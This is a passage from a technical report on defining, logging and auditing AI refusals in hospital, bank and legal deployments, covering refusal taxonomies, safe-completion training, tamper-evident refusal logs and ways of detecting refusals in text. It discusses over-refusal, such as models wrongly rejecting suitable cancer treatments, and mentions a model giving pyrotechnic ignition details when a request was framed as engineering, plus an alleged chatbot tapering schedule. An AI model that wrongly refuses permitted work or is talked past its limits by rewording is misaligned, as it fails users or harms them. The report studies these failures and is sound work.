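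The law cited for a refusal category may govern what the reply must say without requiring the refusal itself. For example, California's AB 3030 applies to health facilities that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. It requires them to state that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. The law doesn't forbid dosing advice, so a California hospital would cite it for the wording of its reply and would need another basis for declining to give the advice.

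A bank and a legal service can use the same fields. These shorter entries cover the pension question and the tenant's settlement.

| Field | Bank: personal investment recommendations | Legal service: advice on a pending case |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether a particular customer should buy, sell, hold or switch an investment | What a particular person should do in a live dispute, or how likely they are to win it |
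| Reason | Suitability depends on the customer's other savings, debts and tolerance for loss | The answer depends on evidence and deadlines the assistant may not have seen |
| Law or standard | In the US, Regulation Best Interest, which governs brokers' recommendations to retail customers | Local rules on who may practise law |
| Permitted users | None; licensed advisers use another tool | None; the service's lawyers use another tool |
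| Just inside | "I'm 58. Should I move my pension into this fund?" | "Should I sign the settlement my landlord's solicitor sent?" |
| Just outside | "What does this fund charge?" | "What does 'full and final settlement' mean?" |
| Response instead | Give the charges and published risk rating; offer an appointment with an adviser | Explain the term; ask the tenant to check the letter for a deadline; offer an urgent call with a lawyer |
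| Owner | Head of investment compliance | Supervising solicitor |
| Last review | 2 June 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
| Reopened by | A new product, rule change, model update or complaint of loss | A change in housing law or court procedure, a model update or a missed deadline |

### Policy text and model behaviour

An entry records what a system should decline, which may differ from what it actually declines. Many people confused policy with behaviour when OpenAI changed its usage policies on 29 October 2025 to combine the rules for its various products into one set. OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred customers from using its services for "provision of tailored advice that requires a license ...", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

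Many reports described OpenAI's policy on professional advice as a ban on medical and legal answers. CLEAR, an association concerned with professional licensing, said in its notice *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing* that diagnosing a condition or offering investment strategies remained outside "the system's permitted scope".

Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, said on X that the restriction was not new and that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed, in a post quoted in remio's *Decoding the New OpenAI Policy*. OpenAI's earlier rules for developers had already restricted tailored legal, medical and financial advice without a qualified professional's review. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson told clients that people could still ask the tools for such advice and that the revision was essentially an attempt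 to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* also described the clause as a way to shift responsibility to users, and reported that ChatGPT would still draft a contract if asked.

Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, the clause now bars customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless there is appropriate professional involvement. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials. OpenAI's summary, *We're updating our Usage Policies*, mentions clearer requirements for high-stakes uses but not this clause, so a deployer who read only the summary could miss it.

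The new wording directly affects the hospital group, which offers such a tool, so the group's entry includes the provider's terms. The clause binds the group but doesn't control the model's answers, so the group still has to test how the model responds to dosing questions.

### Classifying the reason and the wording

Most published schemes for classifying refusals were designed for studying models in general. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals by reason into 16 categories. "Should not" refusals are for requests the model ought to decline, for example because the answer would be illegal or expose private information. "Cannot" refusals come from a limit on the model, such as a missing skill, an inability to produce images or a lack of information.

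Only the "should not" group meets this report's definition of a refusal, but the two groups can be hard to separate. For example, the medicines assistant might tell the patient that it can't advise on half a tablet without knowing her kidney function. This looks like a lack of information, but the policy would forbid the advice even if she typed in her test results. Von Recum and colleagues concluded that no intuitive set of categories can be mutually exclusive, because someone can always construct a request that fails for several reasons at once, such as asking a model that can't draw for an obscene picture. So they allowed several labels for each refusal. The hospital group could do the same, but also choose one main category for each refusal so that its totals add up.

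It can be hard to tell from a reply why a model refused. In their test of agreement, four people independently labelled 501 refusals. All four chose the same single category in 27% of cases, and in 10.2% they chose four or more different categories between them. The sample was deliberately weighted towards unusual cases, so ordinary refusals should be easier to label. But much of the disagreement arose because the model gave no clear reason for refusing, which is also common in ordinary use.

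The researchers also found few examples of the category that matters most to deployers. They call it "chain of command", and it covers refusals caused by a developer's instructions, as most of the hospital's dosing refusals would be. Public training data seldom includes those instructions, so the researchers left the category out of their artificial data. Software trained on that data to label refusals automatically would have little basis for labelling a hospital's refusals.

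*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates a reply's wording from its reason by classifying replies in three layers. The first is whether the model complied fully, partially or not at all, judged by what the reply delivered, because a model may announce a refusal and then answer anyway. The second is the reason the model gave, if any, which could be a lack of ability, a policy or an ethical objection. The third is phrasing, including apologies, sympathy, criticism of the request and offers of an alternative.

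Researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used another model to label the 3,200 replies. The models declined 77% of the requests, complied fully with 17% and complied partially with 4%. A safety filter blocked most of the rest. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason and only 6% cited a policy. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to 4% or lower. Searching a log for "I'm sorry" would therefore miss nearly all of these recent refusals.

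The models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those under "Specialized Advice", a heading that combines medicine, law and finance. Like the hospital's 10%, that average can hide differences between kinds of request. A safety classifier had also marked the prompts as unsafe, so the results may not apply to a patient asking about dizziness. Still, the frequent use of ethical reasons is a risk worth checking for, because a reply that treats her question as improper would have the wrong tone even if the refusal were correct.

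### Partial answers and safe completions

Since 2025 OpenAI has trained its models to give more partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method the company used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught a model to judge the user's intent and then comply or refuse. In the paper's example of how this went wrong, OpenAI's o3 model supplied the electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when asked for the same details more bluntly.

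The newer training judges the reply. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers a reason and alternatives. Each reply then receives two scores between 0 and 1, *s* for safety and *h* for helpfulness, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*.

A dangerous reply earns nothing, however helpful it is, because *s* is zero. A safe but useless reply earns little. When a full answer would break the rules, the model does best by helping in another way, because useful alternatives count towards *h*.

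Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. Human reviewers read paired replies to prompts about illicit behaviour and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other reply more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. These are OpenAI's own results, and its tests concentrated on crime, sexual content, hate speech and private data. They don't establish that safe completions work as well for questions about drug doses, pensions or lawsuits.

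A log with one yes-or-no field for refusal can't show this change. Suppose that after an update, the medicines assistant still declines the same 6,000 requests, but 4,000 of the replies now include useful information about side effects. If the log counts those replies as refusals, the refusal rate stays at 3% and doesn't reflect the improvement. If it counts them as answers, the rate falls to 1%, and the group may wrongly conclude that the assistant has started giving out doses.

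The helpfulness scale in OpenAI's tests would suit the group better. A reply scores 1 if it has no value to the user, 2 if it offers only safety education or general guidance, 3 if it partly meets the request or gives concrete alternatives, and 4 if it fully meets the request. For the patient who wants to halve her tablets, "I can't help with that" scores 1 and a general warning about changing doses scores 2. The reply in the category entry should score 3. Telling her to take half would break the policy, and the researchers did not score policy-breaking replies for helpfulness.

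Reviewers need to record what a reply provided as well as what it withheld, because a partial answer can include something the AI should have refused to provide. In the lamotrigine lawsuit, the chatbot allegedly recommended medical supervision and later wrote a tapering schedule. A reviewer who marked the conversation "redirected" after seeing the recommendation would have missed the schedule.

Definitions of a partial answer also vary. Li and colleagues count a reply as partial compliance only if it delivers some of what the user asked for. If a patient asked about half a tablet and the reply gave facts about dizziness instead, they would label it a refusal with an alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for adjusting a model's replies as it runs, is likewise meant to keep the refusal and add explanation and alternatives. Either convention can work for the hospital group if all its reviewers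 use the same one in every review.

### Refusals that appear as a wrong label

Some professional tools issue verdicts, and an over-cautious verdict can have the same effect as a refusal even though the tool has answered. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in cancer care. The title refers to molecular tumour boards, which are meetings where specialists match treatments to the genetic changes in a patient's cancer. The researchers wrote 500 fictional lung-cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment, and asked AI systems to label the proposal as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information.

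The correct label for 60 cases was "partially supported", meaning that the drug suited the cancer but an oncologist needed to review the plan, for instance because the patient was too frail to manage much self-care. The researchers tested GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, each with four kinds of prompt. Although the prompts defined the label, the eight combinations of model and prompt missed it in 83.3% to 100% of the 60 cases.

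The overall safety scores were still reassuring. GPT-4o with a checklist prompt scored 90.1 out of 100 despite getting none of the 60 cases right. This is partly because the formula gives most weight to not endorsing bad treatments, and for these 60 cases it credits any label other than "supported". A system that rejected every one of these suitable drugs would earn full marks on that part of the score.

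Ashrafi and colleagues call all of these errors over-refusal, which is broader than the term's usual meaning. With the checklist prompt, GPT-4o labelled 29 of the 60 treatments unsupported, and these errors resemble wrongful refusals. It labelled the other 31 fully supported and so dropped the call for an oncologist's review, which is closer to a missed refusal. A hospital would need to count the two types separately, because making the tool less cautious might reduce wrongful refusals but increase missed ones.

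The researchers also built a rule-based checker that mislabelled only 6.7% of the 60 cases. They caution that the rules and test cases share a design, so the result doesn't validate the checker for clinical use. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Human experts found some of the boundaries difficult too. Two oncologists each labelled 50 of the cases. One agreed with the official label every time, and the other in 34 cases. The second oncologist matched it on eight of the ten partially supported cases but on only one of the ten labelled as lacking information, often because this oncologist was willing to decide on the molecular evidence alone. The partially supported label therefore seems usable, but whether a case has enough information is a matter of clinical judgment. Before adopting its boundary examples, the hospital group could have two pharmacists label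 them independently, then rewrite any on which the pharmacists disagree.

### How refusals are received

The reply that a category prescribes can itself do harm, especially to people in distress. *Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 professionals, then interviewed 16 people from the two groups. Thirteen of the users had experienced refusals. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated the psychological impact of example refusals at 3.64 on average, and professionals rated it at 4.07. Both averages are close to neutral, and opinions varied far more within each group than the averages differed between groups.

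The interviews are more informative. Users described refusals as a sudden loss of support they had come to rely on, and some felt blamed. They preferred wording that presented the refusal as a limitation of the system. One liked a chatbot that said it was still learning to talk about a topic, and others wanted chatbots to ask what they meant before declining. Professionals also raised the question of intent, and one noted that if a client asked where to buy methamphetamine, a clinician would first find out what the client was seeking.

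Some users' comments complicate the case for safe completions. One woman found gentle redirections "camouflaged" and came to prefer blunt refusals because they at least made it clear that something she had written had triggered a rule. OpenAI's reviewers had favoured the softer style, but they were comparing single replies from a system they had no relationship with, while she had confided in a chatbot over many conversations. A partial answer that clearly states what it omits might satisfy both her and the reviewers.

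Professionals generally thought that referring people to human care was the safest default, though one worried that giving only a crisis number could feel as if the AI were "hanging up on them". But several users found such referrals patronising or out of reach, and one feared that calling a crisis line would bring the police to her home. Both groups wanted referrals that fitted the person's circumstances, and one professional suggested offering a choice of services.

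The participants were all volunteers in the United States, and most of the example refusals came from online complaints, so the study can't show how common these reactions are. The hospital group could still use the findings to try changes to its own reply. For example, the assistant could tell the patient that it can't check whether half a tablet is safe for her, then let her choose between phoning the pharmacist and asking for a call back.

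## What a refusal log records and how its completeness is checked

The hospital group can check its category entries against the medicines assistant's behaviour only if it has a record of every request, whether the assistant answered or refused it. The group should start each record before any software assesses the request.

### One request, from receipt to phone call

When the patient whose blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy asks the assistant whether she can take half, her message first reaches a gateway, the program that carries messages between patients and the rest of the software. The gateway numbers the request and records the time before any filter reads it. If logging started later and a filter crashed on her question, the log would have no record of it.

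The input filter lets the question through, the router picks a model, and the model replies that it can't advise on halving the dose. The reply also includes how common dizziness is with these tablets and the pharmacy's phone number. The gateway then writes an outcome record with the same request number, showing that the assistant declined the main request but gave some safe information and a referral.

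At 11:30 the patient phones the pharmacy. The pharmacist arranges for the patient's prescriber to review the dose and adds a third record, linked to the request, leaving the outcome record unchanged. Overwriting the outcome record with "resolved" would hide that the assistant turned the patient away and that she waited more than two hours. If a reviewer later judges the refusal wrongful, that judgment should also go in a new linked record.

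ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI system logging, also treats a user's request and its outcome as separate events that each trigger a log entry.

The group should count each patient message as one request. Recording a single outcome for a whole conversation could hide a missed refusal late in the exchange, like the one alleged in the lamotrigine lawsuit. Counting each call to the model could count one reply several times, since the software may call the model more than once to produce it.

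### The fields and their reasons

Here is the full record for the patient's question.

| Field | Entry for this request | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|---|
| Request and conversation numbers | 0048213; C-9120 | They link the outcome, later human action and earlier messages |
| Times of receipt and outcome | 9:14:06; 9:14:09 | They place the refusal before or after an update and expose requests that never finished |
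| Exact model version | The dated version that wrote the reply | One product name can cover versions that refuse differently |
| Policy version | Policy 4.2, with the assistant's instructions of 1 September | Reviewers must judge the refusal by the rules in force that day |
| Filter and router versions | Filter 12; router 3 | Either can change while the model stays the same |
| Layer that refused | Model | It determines who can correct a mistake |
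| Refusal category | Individual dose changes | It lets reviewers calculate error rates for each rule |
| Provider's own code | Reply completed normally | It preserves the original signal if the group's label is wrong |
| User role | Patient | The same question from a pharmacist may deserve an answer |
| Language | English | Filters and instructions may work less well in other languages |
| Response given | Declined the dose change; gave side-effect facts and the pharmacy's number | It separates a bare refusal from a useful partial answer |
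| User's next step | Did not rephrase; phoned the pharmacy at 11:30 | It shows what the refusal cost the patient |
| Human action | Pharmacist referred her to the prescriber | It gives reviewers a professional's response to the same question |
| Location of the text | Restricted store | It tells an authorised reviewer where to find the conversation |

The gateway has to take the model version from the reply, because the model that answers may not be the one the deployer requested. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes an optional feature that retries a request on a second model if a safety classifier blocks it on the first. The response names the model that answered. For about an hour afterward, later messages in the conversation may go straight to the second model, without the marker that normally shows a handover. A log that copied the model's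 name from the request would attribute all those replies to the wrong model.

The provider's code can't replace the hospital's category. Anthropic's categories cover cyber harm, biological harm, building competing AI models, extracting a model's reasoning, and a catch-all for other harms. None is about drug doses, and the category can be permanently blank. A refusal may also come with a written explanation, but Anthropic warns developers not to build software that depends on the wording because it can change.

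Other software may also rename the code before it reaches the log. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes testing software that reports Anthropic's "refusal" code as "content_filter". An engineer who merged these records with ones that keep Anthropic's original code, without translating the labels, could report a fall in refusals that never happened.

A patient who rephrases her question may have been wrongly refused, or she may be trying to get round a correct refusal, so the log should record the rephrasing without treating it as proof of error. The group also needs to set a fixed period, such as 24 hours, within which a patient's next step counts. It will see calls to its own pharmacy but not to pharmacists elsewhere, so the next-step field needs an "unknown" option. If staff enter "no" whenever they find no call, the log will overstate how many patients never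 reached anyone.

Recording a role instead of a name reduces the privacy risk, but a combination of fields can still identify someone. If only one patient at a small clinic writes in Tigrinya, the language and the time may be enough to identify that patient.

### Refusals in ordinary prose

Most of the hospital's refusals will have no useful machine-readable flag. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven codes for why a reply ended, including normal completion, reaching the length limit and refusal. Even a coded refusal arrives as a successful web response, while a real failure, such as an overloaded server, has an error status. A monitoring program that watches only for errors will therefore miss the refusal.

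Anthropic notes that the refusal code can mark the model's decision to refuse as well as a block by a classifier. But the reply about the blood-pressure tablets is a complete, polite paragraph that follows the hospital's instructions, so it will probably have the same code as an ordinary answer and be counted as one in a log based only on the code.

The group could tell the model to label each reply "answered", "partly answered" or "declined". This takes little effort, but the label may not match what the reply contains. A separate classifier could instead read and label every finished reply, with pharmacists checking some of its decisions. With either method, the group should record what assigned the label and which version was in use. Otherwise, if an improved classifier raises the measured refusal rate, the group could mistake this for a change in the assistant's behavior.

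The log entry for a partial answer needs one main outcome and separate fields for what the reply gave and what it withheld. The reply about dizziness counts as a refusal with useful information because it withheld the main thing the patient asked for. A reply that fully explained a label but left one side question unanswered counts as an answer.

A filter can also interrupt a reply. Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished text, which is sensible if they might otherwise reuse it. But if the assistant displays words as the model writes them, a patient may have read "You can usually halve these tablets" before the filter acts. The log should preserve what appeared on the patient's screen, even if the assistant then removed it.

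### The October draft and its count

The most specific public proposal for logging refusals is *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), which sets out a format for refusal records and a test of whether they are complete. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has one author, and the IETF has not adopted it. The fourth revision, dated 24 October 2026, expires on 27 April 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

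Kamimura wrote the draft in response to an episode in January 2026. According to the draft, the AI system Grok produced millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that its moderation was working. Nobody outside the company could check that claim. The draft's sample categories reflect this origin, covering sexual images, terrorism, hate and copyright, but not professional advice. Deployers may use their own categories, so the hospital could substitute the ones it already has.

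The draft defines four types of event:

- ATTEMPT records that a request arrived, and the system must create it before any safety check begins.
- DENY records a refusal.
- GENERATE records that the system produced content.
- ERROR records a failure that was not a policy decision.

Each of the last three is an outcome and must give the number of the attempt it belongs to. Kamimura's completeness rule is that every attempt has exactly one outcome. If *A* is the number of attempts and *D*, *G* and *E* are the numbers of denials, generations and errors, then

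*A* = *D* + *G* + *E*.

At midnight on the last day of the month, the hospital group runs this check on its log. It finds 200,000 attempts but only 199,940 outcomes (5,930 denials, 193,988 generations and 22 errors). The gap is 60, or 0.03% of attempts.

The totals alone understate the problem, because a surplus of outcomes for one request can cancel a shortage for another. The analyst therefore matches the records by request number and counts *U*, attempts with no outcome; *X*, surplus outcomes for attempts that already have one; and *O*, outcomes with no attempt. These account for the gap exactly:

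*A* − (*D* + *G* + *E*) = *U* − *X* − *O*.

Here *U* is 64, *X* is 4 and *O* is zero, which gives 60.

According to Kamimura's guide to violations, an attempt without an outcome points to incomplete logging or a request still in progress. An outcome without an attempt suggests a fabricated record or a logging failure, and several outcomes for one attempt mean that the data are corrupt.

Of the 64 attempts without outcomes, 12 arrived just before midnight, and their answers appear in the log a few seconds later. The other 52 came within nine minutes on the 17th, while an engineer was installing a new output filter. The web server's separate record of what patients saw shows that the filter replaced all 52 replies with the stock refusal but sent nothing to the log.

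The four extra outcomes come from the fallback feature. In each case, one model refused, a second answered, and the gateway recorded both as final outcomes. Those patients received answers, so the analyst keeps the second model's answer as the outcome and records the first model's refusal in a separate field.

The analyst also reads the 22 errors, although they do not affect the gap. In each case, a provider's classifier had blocked the request and returned an empty reply with a refusal code. The gateway recorded an error because the reply contained no text. The completeness rule can't detect this mistake because each attempt still had one outcome, although it was the wrong type.

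| | Denials | Generations | Errors | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 5,930 | 193,988 | 22 | 199,940 |
| Answers that finished after midnight | | +12 | | +12 |
| Filter blocks missing from the log | +52 | | | +52 |
| First refusals in fallback requests | −4 | | | −4 |
| Refusals recorded as errors | +22 | | −22 | 0 |
| Corrected count | 6,000 | 194,000 | 0 | 200,000 |

The 52 missing blocks are a tiny share of the month's requests, but they are nearly 1% of its refusals and all come from one new filter. A reviewer using the first count would have had no evidence of what the filter did during its installation. The analyst should add the missing outcomes as new records, marked "reconstructed" and dated when they are added, so later readers can distinguish them from records made at the time.

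The corrected totals still depend on how the group labels prose refusals. If the gateway filed all of them as generations, the count would still balance, but most refusals would not be recorded as refusals. Kamimura's draft excludes classification methods, so a deployer has to check its labels separately.

### Signed receipts and what they leave open

The group's analyst can edit the log, and someone malicious could too. Kamimura uses hashes, signatures and receipts to address tampering. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different string. A digital signature shows which system issued a record and whether anyone has altered it since.

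Under the draft, the AI system signs each event and should register it with a separate transparency service, which adds it to a log designed to prevent changes or deletions. The service returns a signed receipt as proof of registration. To verify a refusal, an auditor needs the attempt, the denial and a valid receipt for each. If the hospital later deleted the denial from its own database, the receipt and the service's log would still show that it had existed.

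This mechanism comes from *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, which the IETF published in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard. The architecture has IETF consensus, unlike Kamimura's application of it to refusals. The paper's examples concern software supply chains, where a buyer may want to know who issued a security report and whether they later withdrew it. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that such a log can't stop a dishonest organisation from signing false statements, but it preserves them as evidence.

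Someone could also alter records before the hospital registers them. With daily registration, they could change an afternoon's refusals that evening and obtain valid receipts for the altered versions. Kamimura suggests daily registration for a basic system and registration within minutes for one under legal record-keeping duties.

Requests that never enter the log are a larger gap. If the group's phone app bypasses the gateway and sends some questions directly to the model, the log records no attempts for them and its count still balances. Kamimura states that the draft can't detect this. The hospital could compare its logged attempts with the web server's count of messages, which is independent of the gateway. The provider's bill is a worse comparison, because requests blocked by the hospital's input filter never reach the provider, and Anthropic doesn't charge for some refusals that arrive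 before any output.

Deleting an attempt together with its outcome also preserves the equation. Deleting one refusal and its attempt leaves the hospital with 199,999 attempts, 5,999 denials and 194,000 generations. An auditor can find the deletion only by comparing the log with a record made before it, such as the transparency service's log or a signed count for that batch. The service does not check the equation, and if it colludes with the hospital, the draft offers no protection.

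A valid record also doesn't show that a refusal was correct. All 6,000 of the hospital's refusals could be wrongful, with every signature valid and every attempt matched to an outcome.

Kamimura reports no known implementation outside the author's own body, the VeritasChain Standards Organization. The organization has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft, and no regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records as evidence. The equation needs only request numbers and a consistent rule for outcomes, so the hospital can still use it now. Receipts are harder to justify until the group has an outside party to check them.

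### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), also an individual Internet-Draft that the IETF has not adopted, proposes a broader format for AI agents that carry out tasks such as making payments. Its most useful rule for refusals is that a system must record its decision to deny an action before the action could take place. A record written afterwards shows what happened but can't prove that a check blocked the action.

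In Sharif's scheme, each record in a session includes a hash of the previous record. If someone removes a request and its refusal from the middle of the session, the hash in the next record no longer matches, so the chain can reveal a deletion that Kamimura's equation would miss. But each session has its own chain, so deleting a whole session leaves the other chains intact. If a chain is unsigned, someone able to rewrite every later record could also hide a deletion by recomputing the hashes. This is one reason Sharif recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate system.

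For systems with verified identities, Sharif recommends that a component independent of the agent write the log, as the hospital's gateway does. The draft also proposes keeping one copy that staff can search and a second that nobody can change, with the second preferably run by a compliance team or outside auditor. Regularly comparing the two would reveal any changes to the searchable copy. The records need little storage. Sharif estimates that each takes between 500 and 2,000 bytes, so two records for each of the hospital's 200,000 requests would take up less than one gigabyte a month.

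The draft's standard reasons for denial concern permissions, such as a revoked identity or a sanctioned payee, so the hospital would again have to add its own. The draft's legal claims also need checking. It gives August 2026 as the start date for the EU's logging duties for high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed them. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, but the standard's title is *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*.

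### Keeping the text or only a hash

Kamimura's draft requires a hash of each prompt and forbids storing the prompt itself. The aim is to keep the log from collecting harmful material, which is a strong reason for requests to create illegal images but a much weaker one for a question about dizziness. A pharmacist who sees only a hash can't tell whether the patient asked to halve her tablets or asked what "twice daily" meant. If the log contains nothing else about what was said, nobody can check whether the refusals were mistaken.

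If the patient complains and supplies a copy of her question, the hospital can hash the copy and check whether it matches the hash in the record. The hospital can also use hashes to find exact repeats of a question, but not to group similar ones, because adding a question mark changes the whole hash.

Hashes also don't protect questions that somebody can guess. Sharif writes that a hash can't be reversed to recover the original data, but somebody could hash each likely question and look for matches in the log. If there were 500 medicines and 20 common ways to ask about each, an ordinary computer could hash all 10,000 possible questions in a tenth of a second, at Sharif's estimate of about 0.01 milliseconds per hash. Kamimura acknowledges this risk and recommends access controls, limits on the rate of queries and limited retention. Mixing a secret key into each hash would also stop outsiders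 from checking guesses, provided that the hospital kept the key away from the log.

Sharif's draft also bars raw text from the audit log, but it avoids the conflict by allowing an organisation to keep the text in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by record number. Birkholz and colleagues similarly allow an organisation to sign a hash of sensitive content and keep the content elsewhere. Some deployers must keep the text, because a broker-dealer that deleted its chatbot's exchanges with investors would break the retention rule. Such a firm can comply with Kamimura's ban only if the ban covers the refusal log and not the firm's other files.

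The deployer must then decide how much text the separate system should hold. Full text is the most useful to reviewers because it lets them judge any refusal, search the answers for missed refusals and trace a conversation back to the point where it went wrong. But a single breach could expose 200,000 questions about people's illnesses, and curious staff could look up a neighbour. For a law firm, storing full text would also increase the risks to confidentiality and privilege.

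Redacted text, from which software has removed identifying details, suits some fields better than others. A bank can remove a name and account number and still see that a 58-year-old customer asked about moving her pension. Medical questions are harder to redact. Suppose a patient writes that she is 71, has kidney failure and wants to halve her tablets. Her age and illness might help to identify her, but without them a pharmacist can't judge how dangerous an answer would have been. In a legal dispute, the facts themselves may reveal the client even after the software removes every name. ISO/IEC's draft sets a demanding test for de-identification, under which nobody should be able to identify the person directly or indirectly.

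Redaction software can therefore leave in too much or remove too much, and the group should have people check for both errors before relying on it. Once the original is gone, nobody can restore a detail removed by mistake. Sharif's format lets an organisation keep a hash of the unredacted content, but the hash can only confirm whether a copy is genuine.

A sealed sample keeps full text for only some requests. The gateway might select one request in 50 at random, before the assistant responds, and encrypt the question, the reply and the earlier messages in the conversation. The privacy officer, who does not run the assistant, would hold the key, open the sample for named pharmacists and record each opening. In the example month, this would preserve about 4,000 requests, including about 120 refusals. A reviewer could check that nobody had altered an opened question by hashing it and comparing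 the result with the hash in the log.

A breach of the sample would expose far fewer patients, but if a patient reports an injury, there is only a 2% chance that the sample contains her request. The group could also save the text whenever a patient complains or a pharmacist reports a problem, as long as the software holds recent conversations for a few days before deleting them. It should mark those cases separately, because they are chosen for being unusual and would distort any estimate from the random sample. A sample of 120 refusals may be too small for some categories, in which case the gateway could seal a larger share of refusals once the outcome is known.

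A sealed sample with saved complaints is probably the best compromise for the hospital, since its pharmacists need exact clinical details but not every patient's conversation. A broker-dealer already has to keep the full text, so it gains more from restricting who can open the archive. A law firm could use a small sealed sample that its own lawyers control and the software supplier can't access.

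Each arrangement must also allow for deletion when a person has a right to it. Sharif would replace a deleted record with a note of the deletion and keep the original's hash, so that the chain can still be verified. Deletion is easier for the hospital, which can remove the text from the separate store and leave the log unchanged, but if the question is guessable, its hash may still reveal what the patient asked. The hospital could prevent this by destroying the secret key used for that patient's hashes, if it had given each patient a separate key from the start.

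## Estimating wrongful and missed refusals from the log

The hospital group's pharmacists have to read a sample of the medicines assistant's 6,000 refusals and a sample of its 194,000 answers to estimate how many of each were wrong. Software first has to separate the refusals from the answers, usually by their text alone.

### Finding refusals in free text

Phrase matching takes the least work of the methods. A program searches each reply for wording such as "I can't help with that". Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, used it on 2,390 conversations from a competition in which students defend computer networks, and it counted more refusals than human readers did. One of their search patterns was advice to consult a professional. A medicines assistant might add that advice to nearly every good answer, and the hospital would then wrongly count those answers as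 refusals.

A phrase list can also miss refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, keyword matching detected only 56.4% of refusals. At that rate, the hospital would count 3,384 of its 6,000 refusals and record the other 2,616 as answers.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell refusals from answers. It usually does better than a phrase list because it doesn't depend on exact wording. But *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing chatbots in real applications, warns that ready-made classifiers learn from generic data and may not recognise how a particular application refuses. They might miss the hospital's reply about dizziness, for example, because it includes side-effect facts and a phone number and doesn't resemble a blunt refusal to help with a crime.

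The third method is to use a general-purpose language model as a judge, giving it the reply and a written definition of refusal. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which tests whether models help people get round unjust or absurd rules, used a judge to sort replies into those that helped, deflected or refused. Two human reviewers agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other. They agreed with it much less about harm, which the judge reported more often than they did. A hospital could therefore reasonably use a judge to find refusals, but has less reason to trust one to decide whether a refusal was right.

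A simple percentage of agreement can make a poor judge look good. In *PowerBench* (2026), most of the five human annotators marked 6 of 60 replies as harmful, and the judge marked none. The judge agreed with the majority on 90% of the replies without finding a single harmful one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

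Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The PowerBench judge always chose "not harmful" and the human majority chose it 90% of the time, so observed and chance agreement are both 90%, and kappa is 0.

These are recent results for the three methods, each measured against human labels. They come from different sets of replies, so small differences between rows mean little. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested WildGuard, a publicly available classifier.

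| Method | Source | Replies checked | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | Campbell and colleagues | 200 | 80.0% | 0.60 |
| Phrase matching | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 200 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| Trained classifier | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | The same 200 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained classifier (WildGuard) | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | 50 | 96.0% | 0.92 |
| Language-model judge | *Blind Refusal* | 200 | Not stated | 0.89 and 0.93 with two reviewers |

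Partial answers are the hardest to label. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators had an overall kappa of 0.84, but they agreed on 97% of full refusals and only 49% of partial ones. The labels in *RAW* (2026), a method for measuring how refusals affect users, are also least reliable for soft refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) combined a phrase list with a small language-model judge, then had three people read 500 of the replies labelled as refusals. By majority vote, 136 (27.2%) contained a substantive answer.

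A judge model may also refuse to assess some cases. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one model refused to assess a quarter of the items in a test of relevance, while another assessed them all. The missing judgments are unlikely to be random, because a judge is more likely to refuse sensitive questions, which the assistant also tends to refuse. The hospital should record these cases as unjudged and send them to a pharmacist.

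Before relying on a judge, the group should test it on replies that were not used to write its instructions. Li and colleagues put 25 human-coded examples into their judge's prompt and tested the judge on 100 others. Adding more judges may not help. RefusalBench, a test of biology prompts, uses a panel of three (*RefusalBench*, 2026), but in PowerBench panels of three or five did no better than the single judge.

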